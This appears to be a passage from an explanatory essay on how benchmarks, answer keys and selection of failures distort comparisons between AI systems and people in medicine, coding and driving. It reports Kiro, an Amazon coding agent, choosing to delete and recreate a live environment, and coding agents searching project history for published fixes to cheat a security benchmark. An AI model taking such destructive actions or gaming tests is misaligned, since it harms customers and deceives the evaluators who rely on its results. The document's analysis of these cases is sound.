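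This is a sound way to measure sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases a reader clears, because each uses only one of the two groups. The trouble starts when someone combines them into a single accuracy figure. If $p$ is the prevalence, the share of cases that have the disease, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{specificity}$$

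Suppose an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a human has 80% and 96%.

| Out of 1,000 cases | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Right, if 500 have cancer | 900 | 880 |
| Right, if 6 have cancer | 900 | 959 |
| Cancers found, out of 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| False alarms, out of 994 healthy women | 99 | 40 |

The AI is more accurate than the human on the cancer-heavy test set but less accurate in the clinic, although neither reader has changed. With these figures, the AI is more accurate only if more than 37.5% of the cases have cancer, which is far above the rate in any screening clinic.

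The clinic may still have reason to prefer the AI even though the human is more accurate, because accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless recall as equally bad, and hardly anyone thinks they are. A program that called every woman healthy would be right in 994 cases out of 1,000, more often than either the human or the AI. Per 1,000 women, the AI finds 0.6 more cancers than the human and raises about 60 more false alarms, or roughly 100 for each extra cancer. The choice depends on whether finding that cancer is worth recalling 100 healthy women. Some services might accept that if a recall means one more image and an anxious week, but they might not if it often means a biopsy or if the clinic has no staff to see the extra women.

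The two readers may be equally skilled. Many such programs give each image a score, and the hospital chooses the score above which it recalls the woman. If the scores of women with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, raising the AI's threshold until its specificity reached 96% would reduce its sensitivity to about 79%, almost the same as the human's. The AI would then differ from the human only in recalling women more readily, and would be no better or worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Comparing the two readers' sensitivities at the same specificity would show this.

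### Readers who seldom see a cancer

The calculation assumes that the human's 80% and 96% would be the same in the clinic, but people seem to read images differently when disease is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms into the routine work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the test mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that prevalence in the clinic rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session that they knew was part of a study.

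The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, though chance could explain that difference. Someone who expects to find nothing wants stronger evidence before reporting something, and Evans and colleagues point out that this is usually sensible.

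The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not be the whole explanation. The researchers could hardly have kept the setting the same, because radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal images. Simpler experiments can isolate rarity. In one described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half the displays had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

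Rarity therefore probably makes radiologists miss more abnormal cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gur's radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, even though their laboratory sets also contained a high proportion of abnormal cases.

A program with a fixed threshold gives an image the same score whatever came before it, so a test set packed with cancers can make people look more sensitive than they are at work without changing the program's sensitivity. If the human in the example falls to 65% sensitivity in the clinic and rises to 97% specificity, the AI finds 1.5 more cancers per 1,000 women than the human does and raises about 70 more false alarms. That is 46 false alarms for each extra cancer instead of 100, which strengthens the argument for using the AI even though the human's lead in accuracy is slightly larger than before.

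### From chosen cases to the patients who turn up

Tests of general diagnosis, by contrast, often use the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases that Microsoft gave its system. These cases are unusually difficult and, as *AI Consilium* (2026) acknowledges, leave out the time pressure of routine work.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models on these cases and on ordinary emergency patients. On 70 of the journal's cases, an early version called o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, 88.6% of the time. The researchers then picked 76 patients at random from a Boston emergency department, gave o1 and two senior doctors the same written notes from three stages of each visit, and graded all three by the same standard.

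| Notes available | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage the AI scored 21 points lower than its predecessor had on the journal cases, but it still did better than both doctors. Missing information seems to explain much of the drop, because the score rose in the later rows as the notes filled up. The AI's lead also shrank, since it was right for nine more patients than the better doctor at triage but only two more on admission. An estimate based on the journal cases would therefore overestimate how often the AI is right about ordinary patients, though it still did better than the doctors with them.

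These patients were also unrepresentative of the emergency department, because *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, sampled only people whom the hospital admitted. That excluded anyone who went home with a sprain or indigestion. An AI that suspected serious disease in everybody would be penalized little on such a sample, just as an overcautious reader is when half the mammograms show cancer.

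How a case is written up can matter as much as the choice of patient. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four small language models several descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and had them choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time with records that reconstructed what the hospital knew when each patient arrived, and 39.7% of the time with the kind of tidy summary that benchmarks use. One of the four models had written those summaries from records completed after the diagnosis.

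Deleting the names of diseases from every version left the gap unchanged, but a summary can still reveal a bleeding gut by mentioning black stools. Some patients would have told a doctor about their stools on arrival, and the hospital's database didn't keep the emergency doctor's notes of what patients said. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the 14-point gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The tidy summaries also raised the scores of six AI agents while hardly changing their order, so a benchmark of this kind may rank AI systems fairly well and still overstate their abilities.

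*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, the Google chatbot that had outscored doctors in consultations with actors, with real patients. AMIE interviewed 100 people before urgent appointments at a Boston clinic, and its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated its lists about as highly as the doctors' and found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. AMIE no longer outscored the doctors, but they had received its conversation and its list before seeing each patient. The cases were also fairly straightforward, with one complaint per patient, no emergencies and no mental health problems.

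AI performance doesn't always drop outside the laboratory. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* reports that a program for detecting limb fractures performed consistently on consecutive patients. This may be because detecting a fracture on an X-ray depends less on what somebody chose to write down.

### Who writes the answer key

The AMIE study checked AMIE's diagnoses against the patients' charts eight weeks later, but the doctors who treated those patients had received AMIE's suggestions. If a suggestion led a doctor to a wrong diagnosis and nothing later contradicted it, the study would count AMIE as correct.

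Using expert opinion as the truth causes a similar problem even when the experts never see the AI's answer. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* compared a program with seven reviewers who looked for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. The reviewers' majority vote decided which recordings showed one. By that standard, the first reviewer caught 75% of the seizures and the program 87.5%. When the researchers excluded the first reviewer's vote, that reviewer's score fell to 60% and the program's rose to 100%. The majority now recognised five seizures instead of eight, so the changes depended on only a few recordings, but the reviewer had clearly benefited from having a vote in the standard.

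If an answer key records what most experts saw, an AI that correctly sees something most of them missed is marked as raising a false alarm. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* combined 51 studies of programs that look for bleeding in the brain and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. The studies treated clinicians' evaluations as the truth, so these percentages measure how well the programs agreed with clinicians and can't show whether a program was better than those clinicians.

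A biopsy is a more reliable check on a diagnosis than a vote by experts, but doctors biopsy only the moles they find suspicious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous. A dermatologist biopsies 300 moles, including 90 of the cancers, and misses the other ten. An AI flags 86 of those 90 and nine of the ten the dermatologist missed, so it catches 95 cancers to the dermatologist's 90. But a study that counts only biopsied moles would score the dermatologist 90 out of 90 and the AI 86 out of 90, making the dermatologist look better at finding cancer.

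Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, faced this difficulty with a program that a British hospital used to sort urgent referrals. On 353 biopsied lesions, the AI had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. The dermatologists' sensitivity was lower because the first diagnosis they wrote down for some cancers was harmless. They still ordered biopsies of those lesions, so in practice they caught those cancers too. The figures leave out any cancer that both the AI and the dermatologists dismissed. Both specificities would probably be higher across all referred patients, because the most obviously harmless lesions were not biopsied.

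Sometimes the checking favours the AI. Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Worthwhile or Not?*, ran a program on 1,761 routine brain scans to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst. It raised an alert on 22% of the scans, and at most a quarter of its alerts were right, even when doubtful findings were counted as correct. Specialists reread every scan with an alert, but only a small random sample of the rest. In one of the study's two patient groups, the program cleared 628 scans, and the specialists reread at most 75 of them. Each missed aneurysm they found in that sample would therefore represent at least eight among the 628.

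The study reports that the program caught 94% to 100% of definite aneurysms, while the original radiologists' reports had left out most of the aneurysms that the specialists found. The radiologists' omissions were discovered whenever the program raised an alert, but there was no similar check for most of the program's omissions. The radiologists had also usually been looking for something else. The program probably detected many aneurysms that they overlooked, but its advantage is likely to be smaller than it looks.

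Several remedies exist, but none is complete. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* describes a study in which doctors removed every lesion, suspicious or not, which is feasible for moles but not for breasts or brains. Researchers can instead wait, as Evans and colleagues did when they counted a mammogram as normal only if the woman showed no sign of cancer for at least two years. Researchers can also check a random sample of the cases that everyone called healthy and weight any disease they find to account for the share they sampled. If only opinion is available, the people who write the answer key shouldn't be the ones taking the test, and they shouldn't see the AI's answers.

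### Benchmark tasks and ordinary programming

Programming tests also use tidy cases. The best known, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a change. The AI gets the issue and the project's code, writes a change, and passes if automated tests succeed.

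Every task therefore comes with a description of the problem, a known solution and a way to check it. In a sample METR examined, the human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average. A company might instead ask an engineer to find out why a ten-year-old billing system sometimes produces wrong invoices. Everyone who wrote the system has left, nobody has said which of its thousand files is at fault, and perhaps only an accountant remembers that certain records must be kept until after the audit. The invented coding agent that deleted a customer's table could have passed any test that checked only whether the old files were gone.

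Even the tidy tasks can be flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that issues and their fixes come out of long conversations between people, so the written problem may not match the tests. A test written for one particular solution can reject another that works.

*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes that five coding agents had proposed to real projects. The projects accepted many of them, but closed a substantial share unused or left them waiting. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common reasons, and so were workflow and timing problems, which a benchmark with one task at a time can't reproduce.

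### What the maintainers would have accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, would accept AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's automated tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects, most of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes, all of which the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers knew that some of the changes were human-written, but not which ones.

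The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes. Even after adjusting for this, METR concluded that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The AI percentages below follow from the average gaps METR reports between the two kinds of score.

| | AI, average of five models | Human developers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | about 58% | 100% |
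| Maintainers would accept | about 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, as a share of those that passed | about 39% | 68% |

The human score of 100% on the tests is weak evidence of human skill, because the benchmark was built from these same changes. Here again, one side of the comparison helped determine which answers counted as correct.

The same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though real projects had already judged those changes good enough. Some of their rejections of the AI's changes presumably came from the same strictness or inconsistency, so the AI's 39% acceptance rate doesn't by itself mean that about six in ten of its passing changes were unfit to use. Maintainers accepted the AI's passing changes a little under 60% as often as human ones (39 divided by 68). The AI still does clearly worse, but by much less than if we had assumed that people always succeed.

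This correction is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the AI's relative rate between about 49% and 73%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and this would make 68% too high. Human developers usually revise their work after reviewers comment on it, while each AI had a single attempt, so METR says it was not comparing AI and people under equal conditions.

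Hiding the source of the changes was still worthwhile. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers sometimes reject a change merely because it looks AI-written. METR's maintainers weren't told the source, though they could perhaps guess it from the style.

Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or failed to solve the problem, and the tests did not detect this. The tests seldom rejected sound changes. When maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found a sound change for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, so it doesn't refute OpenAI's complaint about overly strict tests.

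Having maintainers judge an AI's work instead of the tests also shortens its time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the horizon falls from about 50 minutes of human work to about 8. METR considers the individual estimates unstable but the large gap real. The model dates from 2025, so neither number describes the coding agents of late 2026, which may produce changes that maintainers like much better.

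### Questions the AI has already seen

Published test questions can end up in an AI's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar programming tasks but has memorised the solutions to 100 of the 500 tasks in a benchmark. It solves those 100 and 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%. An engineer who scores 65% would look worse than the model on the benchmark but do better on new work.

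SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to leaks, because its issues and their solutions were public before they became a benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that leaked questions and faulty tests had made it a poor measure of the best models, as Baker (2026) reports in *Passing tests are not enough*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Medical cases from journals carry the same risk. In the *AI Consilium* tests, the models even received each article's title, so the researchers couldn't separate memory from reasoning. Researchers can check for memory's effect by comparing cases published before and after a model's training data ends. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier journal cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that chance could explain. But those percentages imply that there were only 34 later cases,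 so the result is compatible with memory adding anything from nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

Better evidence comes from the six cases in Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial. The cases have never been published, so that they remain usable as a test. The model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for the trial's doctors without AI. Memorised answers can't explain that gap, but six cases are too few to establish how large it is.

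People may also have seen the questions before. A doctor who has read the journal for 20 years may recognise a famous case, and a maintainer may remember fixing the bug. A hospital or software company can avoid most of these problems by testing both the AI and people on its own recent patient cases or software requests, as long as it leaves out anyone who handled them the first time.

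## Choosing which failures to examine

A hospital that tests an AI on its own recent patients still has to choose which cases to examine. After a bad week, it will probably start with the ones the AI got wrong, and that choice can determine the result of the comparison.

Imagine 1,000 cases that an AI and a human could each have handled. The human fails in 50 of them, the AI in 40, and both in 15.

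| | AI fails | AI succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fails | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Human succeeds | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Someone who reviews only the AI's 40 failures finds that the human would have avoided 25 of them, or 62.5%, and may want the AI switched off. Someone who reviews only the human's 50 failures finds that the AI would have avoided 35, or 70%, and may want it installed everywhere. Both counts are correct, but each reviewer needs the other's count to see that replacing the human with the AI would prevent 35 failures and add 25, leaving 10 fewer overall.

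The first reviewer would still find 25 out of 40 whether there were five cases in which the human alone fails or 100. The AI would have 20 more failures than the human with five such cases, and 75 fewer with 100.

A one-sided review is biased against the party whose failures we select, because that party failed in every case under review. If two equally good radiologists each miss 50 cancers, 15 of them the same, each would have caught 70% of the other's misses and would therefore seem a great improvement on the other. Showing that someone else would have avoided most of a set of failures is thus no evidence that they are more skilled. One-sided reviews are more useful for learning why failures happen and which people would be worse off after a switch from one party to the other.

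Two reviews can be combined directly only if they cover the same amount of work. If one covers a month of the AI's failures and the other a year of the human's, both counts need to be converted to failures per thousand cases before one is subtracted from the other.

### Fatal crashes with the driver replaced

Waymo's studies of fatal crashes start from human failures. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, roads with speed limits above 45 mph and places where the road had changed, leaving 72 crashes and 91 drivers whom the software could replace.

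Each simulation replaced one driver with the software. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 20 of those crashes without braking or swerving hard, and another vehicle hit it from behind in three of the 39 simulations.

That left 16 conflicts that required urgent action. Scanlon and colleagues later used the same 16 to compare the software with NIEON, Waymo's simulated attentive driver. In these conflicts, the software cut the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON cut it by 84%.

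The original drivers avoided none of the 16 collisions, but only because the researchers had selected fatal crashes. Police had also reported that many of the drivers in the dataset were impaired. The software avoided 12 more collisions than the original drivers and two more than NIEON. NIEON is the fairer comparison because the researchers didn't select crashes that it had failed to avoid. But it is assumed to drive at the software's speed, and in one crash this made it do slightly worse than the original driver, who had been driving a little below the speed limit.

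Sorted as in the table above, the 16 conflicts include four in which both the software and NIEON crashed, two in which only NIEON did, and none in which only the software did. The absence of software-only crashes is encouraging but weak evidence, because the study included only conflicts in which a human driver had a fatal crash. Chandler's drivers must also have escaped a great many conflicts over those ten years. The software might have failed in some of those, but the study could not include them.

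The perfect score in the 52 other simulations has the same weakness. A car that stops at red lights won't repeat a crash that began when a driver ran one, but it may start kinds of crashes that no driver in Chandler had. The 2021 study warns that the crashes it studied may not represent those that automated cars would have if such cars became common, and that its results are not a full estimate of the cars' effect on safety.

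Simulating more crashes doesn't necessarily help. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that artificial sets can contain too many conflicts of one type, and it uses records of real crashes to guide the simulation, which should give a more realistic mix. But if those records come from human drivers, a bigger set will still contain mostly the kinds of crashes that humans have.

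### Flaws that programmers had already written

Software researchers can do something similar with security flaws, because public projects keep both the faulty code and the repair. For *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 files in which a programmer had introduced a flaw. They cut each file off just before the faulty lines and let an early version of Copilot, a programming assistant, continue.

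Copilot wrote the same flaw as the programmers in 51 cases (33%) and the same fix they later made in 39 (25%). In the remaining 63, its code matched neither. Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers.

The study doesn't support that conclusion. The programmers had a failure rate of 100% because their code was chosen for its flaws, so Copilot could only tie or do better. A second programmer given the same files wouldn't have repeated every flaw either, and might have repeated fewer than Copilot did. The researchers also didn't check the 63 unmatched answers for security, or look for new flaws in the others. Even if all 39 repairs were sound, the share of insecure answers could be anywhere from 33% to 75%.

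The bigger gap is that the study has no information about how Copilot would handle code that programmers had written safely. Suppose the 153 flawed pieces came from 10,000 similar ones and the other 9,847 were sound. If we generously assume that Copilot's 102 other answers were all secure, it would remove 102 flaws. It would still make the code less secure overall if it added a flaw to just over 1% of the sound pieces.

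Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used a similar selection and came to a much gloomier view of AI. Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI and accepting what it writes with little checking. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness. They built each task as follows:

1. Find a change that repaired a known security flaw and added tests for it.
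2. Go back to the version before the repair, in which the human's code worked but failed the new security tests.
3. Delete that feature, and have a language model write a request for it that leaves out any mention of security.
4. Give the request and the rest of the project to a coding agent, then test whether its code works and whether it is secure.

The agent that most often produced working code used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked in 57% of tasks but both worked and passed the security tests in only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

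One task was to write a function that checks passwords. The agent's version returns an answer immediately if an account has no usable password, while the secure version does a dummy check first so that every reply takes about the same time. Without the dummy check, an attacker can time the replies to work out which usernames exist. The agent's code would pass ordinary tests, since it gives the right answers.

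On SusVibes, the original programmers' first attempts would score 100% for working code and 0% for secure code. The agent's code is therefore more secure than those first attempts, but it does far worse than the repaired versions, which pass every test. Neither human score measures how well programmers handle such requests, because the way the tasks were selected determined both scores in advance. To get a real human baseline, researchers would have to give the 186 requests to programmers who had never seen the projects, also without mentioning security.

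Zhao and colleagues say that people who accept any solution that works will introduce a flaw about 80% of the time. That may hold for requests like those in SusVibes, but somebody had already introduced a flaw when carrying out each of those. A request to change the colour of a button offers fewer opportunities for one. SusVibes is good evidence that working code from these agents could be dangerous, but a poor guide to how often it is.

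Later agents improved more at writing working code than at writing secure code. Endor Labs, a software-security company, runs an extended version of the benchmark. In its March 2026 snapshot, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced working code in 62.6% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 17.3%. Some agents had searched the projects' history for the human fix, so the company added a check for cheating. It later ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 first on both measures, and stopped counting some tasks because models might remember the published fix.

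### Reviews that begin with the AI

When researchers start with the AI's work instead, they usually lack evidence about people. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one security flaw in 91.0% of the AI-written applications that their makers had put online. That figure alone can't show that AI writes less secure applications than people do, because software written by people often has flaws too. Asare and colleagues cite a 2022 industry report that found a known flaw in 81% of 2,049 codebases written by people. The two studies looked at different kinds of software and probably searched in different ways, so the ten-point gap between them means little.

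The 2026 study is more useful for explaining the flaws. It traces them to eight recurring kinds of failure, grouped as defects of memory, objectives and knowledge. A developer can use this analysis to improve an agent without knowing whether people do better.

Reviews of an AI's failures can also miss the ones that a human prevented. In 2019 Waymo's cars covered more than 6.1 million miles, many of them with a test driver on board. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) therefore included simulations of what might have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over. According to Scanlon and colleagues' summary, there were 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones, so leaving out the simulations would have hidden more than half of the total. The 2020 paper cautions that such simulations predict what could have happened but can't establish what would have happened, because other people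 on the road might have reacted differently.

### The Kiro outage

Companies often have to answer for one AI failure at a time, usually after a newspaper has found it. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours.

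Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or through manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

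Employees gave the newspaper a somewhat different account. They said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed approval from a second person, which such changes normally require. They also described an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the Financial Times that this disruption hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

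Amazon's reply compares Kiro with a human in a single case, and it shows only that an engineer with those permissions *could* have deleted the environment, which is a very low standard of proof. The comparison should depend on whether an engineer with the same job to do would have deleted it, and how often engineers do. The permissions don't settle this, because they explain why the deletion was possible but not why Kiro chose it. The permissions and Kiro's choice can both be causes of the outage.

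Amazon could test its reply with evidence it probably has.

| Evidence | Would support Amazon's reply | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Engineers working by hand often had the same access | Engineers rarely used that access without the agent |
| Peer review | Manual changes could also go ahead without approval | Only the agent's changes escaped review |
| Speed | A person would have deleted the system in one step too | A person would have had time to notice and stop |
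| Frequency | People delete live systems as often per thousand similar changes | The agent does so more often |

The public evidence on peer review is mixed. Amazon made it mandatory for production access (access to systems customers are using) only after the outage, which suggests that an engineer working by hand might also have skipped review. But if approval was the normal practice, as the employees said, a colleague would probably have checked an engineer's change first. Amazon could also give the original task to several engineers on a copy of the system. If none of them thought of deleting the system, the reply would look much weaker.

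Frequency is the most important row and the hardest to fill in. Suppose people delete a live system in one of every 100,000 changes and an agent does so in one of every 10,000. The accident "could occur" with either, but the agent causes it ten times as often. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 changes without a deletion. If Amazon's agents had made only a few thousand comparable changes, having no evidence that they were worse than people would not be reassuring.

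Fortune (2026) later reported that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid a pattern. A count of all the incidents, with the number of changes made with and without AI, would help settle the question.

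Collecting more news stories about AI failures would not show how often similar failures happen without AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records the Kiro outage and Amazon's denial, but a database of AI incidents would not include an engineer who deleted a system by hand that same week. AWS had a much worse outage in October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline. Amazon blamed it on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so even a long list of coding-agent failures would leave it out.

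### Failures that no human would make

Some AI failures have no human equivalent. A car's software may mistake a reflection for a lorry and brake hard on an empty road, or a coding agent may call a function that has never existed. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath, which an attentive driver would almost certainly not have done.

A test built from human failures contains none of these. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024), which describes a plan for collecting dangerous situations to test automated cars, separates dangers that come from human behaviour from those that come from the car's sensing and planning, and adds a third source, the transfer of control between car and driver. Yet the project chose its recording sites partly from accident databases and police records, which presumably describe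 mostly human crashes. Those sites are sensible places to observe human mistakes, but a car with poor sensors may get into trouble somewhere with no accident record.

A review of the AI's failures has the opposite problem. A human would have avoided every strange failure, so a reviewer who reads twenty in a row may decide that the AI is hopeless. In the 1,000 cases, the AI would still fail less often than the human even if all 25 of the failures that only the AI made were of this kind. People also fail in ways that a machine can't, such as falling asleep at the wheel.

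The ratio of an AI's failure rate to a human's is little use here. If people almost never make a certain mistake, an AI that makes it once in a million miles can look far worse by that measure, whether the mistake kills someone or scratches a bumper. It is better to report how often each kind of failure happens per mile, patient or task, and how much damage it does, and then compare the total damage for the AI and for people.

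### Sampling before anyone knows the outcome

Evaluators can avoid choosing cases by their outcome if they choose them before seeing the results. A hospital could take every scan from March, or a random selection of them, and have both the AI and a radiologist read each one without seeing the other's answer. Strange failures and cases that both readers get right would then appear as often as they do in ordinary work.

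This takes more cases than people expect. In the table, the AI and the human differ in 60 of the 1,000 cases, splitting 35 to 25. Two equally good readers could easily split that way by chance, and the 95% interval for the net gain runs from about 5 more failures to 25 fewer. If the rates stayed the same, the hospital would need roughly 2,300 cases before it could just distinguish a gain of that size from chance, and about twice as many to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

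A hospital that already uses the AI and knows about all 40 of its failures can save some work by having radiologists read only a sample of the scans that the AI got right. They read the 40 scans it failed on afresh, mixed with others so that nobody can guess which are which, and a random quarter of the 960 it got right. In the example, they would fail on about nine of those 240. Each stands for four scans, so the hospital would estimate that the AI had prevented about 35 failures. This estimate is rough, because the sample could easily contain six or twelve such failures instead of nine, but it fills in the part of the table that a review of the AI's failures leaves blank.

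For cars, the nearest equivalent is a complete count of crashes for both AI and human drivers, as in the rate comparisons. Random audits are little help with rare disasters. If an agent deletes a live system once in 10,000 changes, an audit of 500 changes has about a 95% chance of finding no deletions. To study such rare failures, a software company needs the full log of changes, including the ones a colleague stopped in time.

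## Deciding whether to deploy automated cars

A favourable crash rate means that, over the miles counted, a fleet crashed less often than people driving in the same areas. Waymo's fleet has done so by a wide margin. But a regulator deciding whether to let the cars into another city, or a company deciding whether to release new software, has to predict future crashes. Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" by testing the software against its own criteria, not by relying on its crash comparison.

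Companies still use the average to answer complaints that have little to do with it. When people in Austin, Texas, objected that Waymos were driving past stopped school buses, a spokesperson replied that the cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. None of those incidents had ended in a collision, so they could not have affected that figure.

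### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are difficult to compare because human drivers rarely cause them either. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate was lower. If $F$ is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of no deaths in $n$ miles is $(1-F)^n$. For 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%, which gives

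$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $n$, the distance the cars must drive without a death, is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so by the same formula $n$ is only about 4 million miles without an injury.

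Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance required, but there had been fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two in the first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The other was probably the one that Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and landed in the path of another car. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, but its category for serious injuries and deaths contains three crashes through June 2026, so two or three have probably been fatal.

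Each fatal crash increases the distance needed. Kalra and Paddock give a version of the formula that allows for failures, which produces these figures:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 580 million |
| 3 | 710 million |

Waymo therefore needs two to three times the miles it has driven. It covered about 100 million in the first half of 2026, and at that pace would reach 580 million around the end of 2027. Even a fleet much safer than human drivers could easily have another fatal crash before then, which would again raise the number of miles needed. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

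Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse rate than that of American drivers, who have about one death per 80 million miles. But at the human rate we would expect 1.6 deaths over that distance, and the difference between 1.6 and 2 could easily be chance. The comparison also makes Waymo look worse than it is, because it counts crashed vehicles for Waymo but deaths for human drivers. A fatal seven-car crash counts against Waymo if any of the seven cars was a Waymo.

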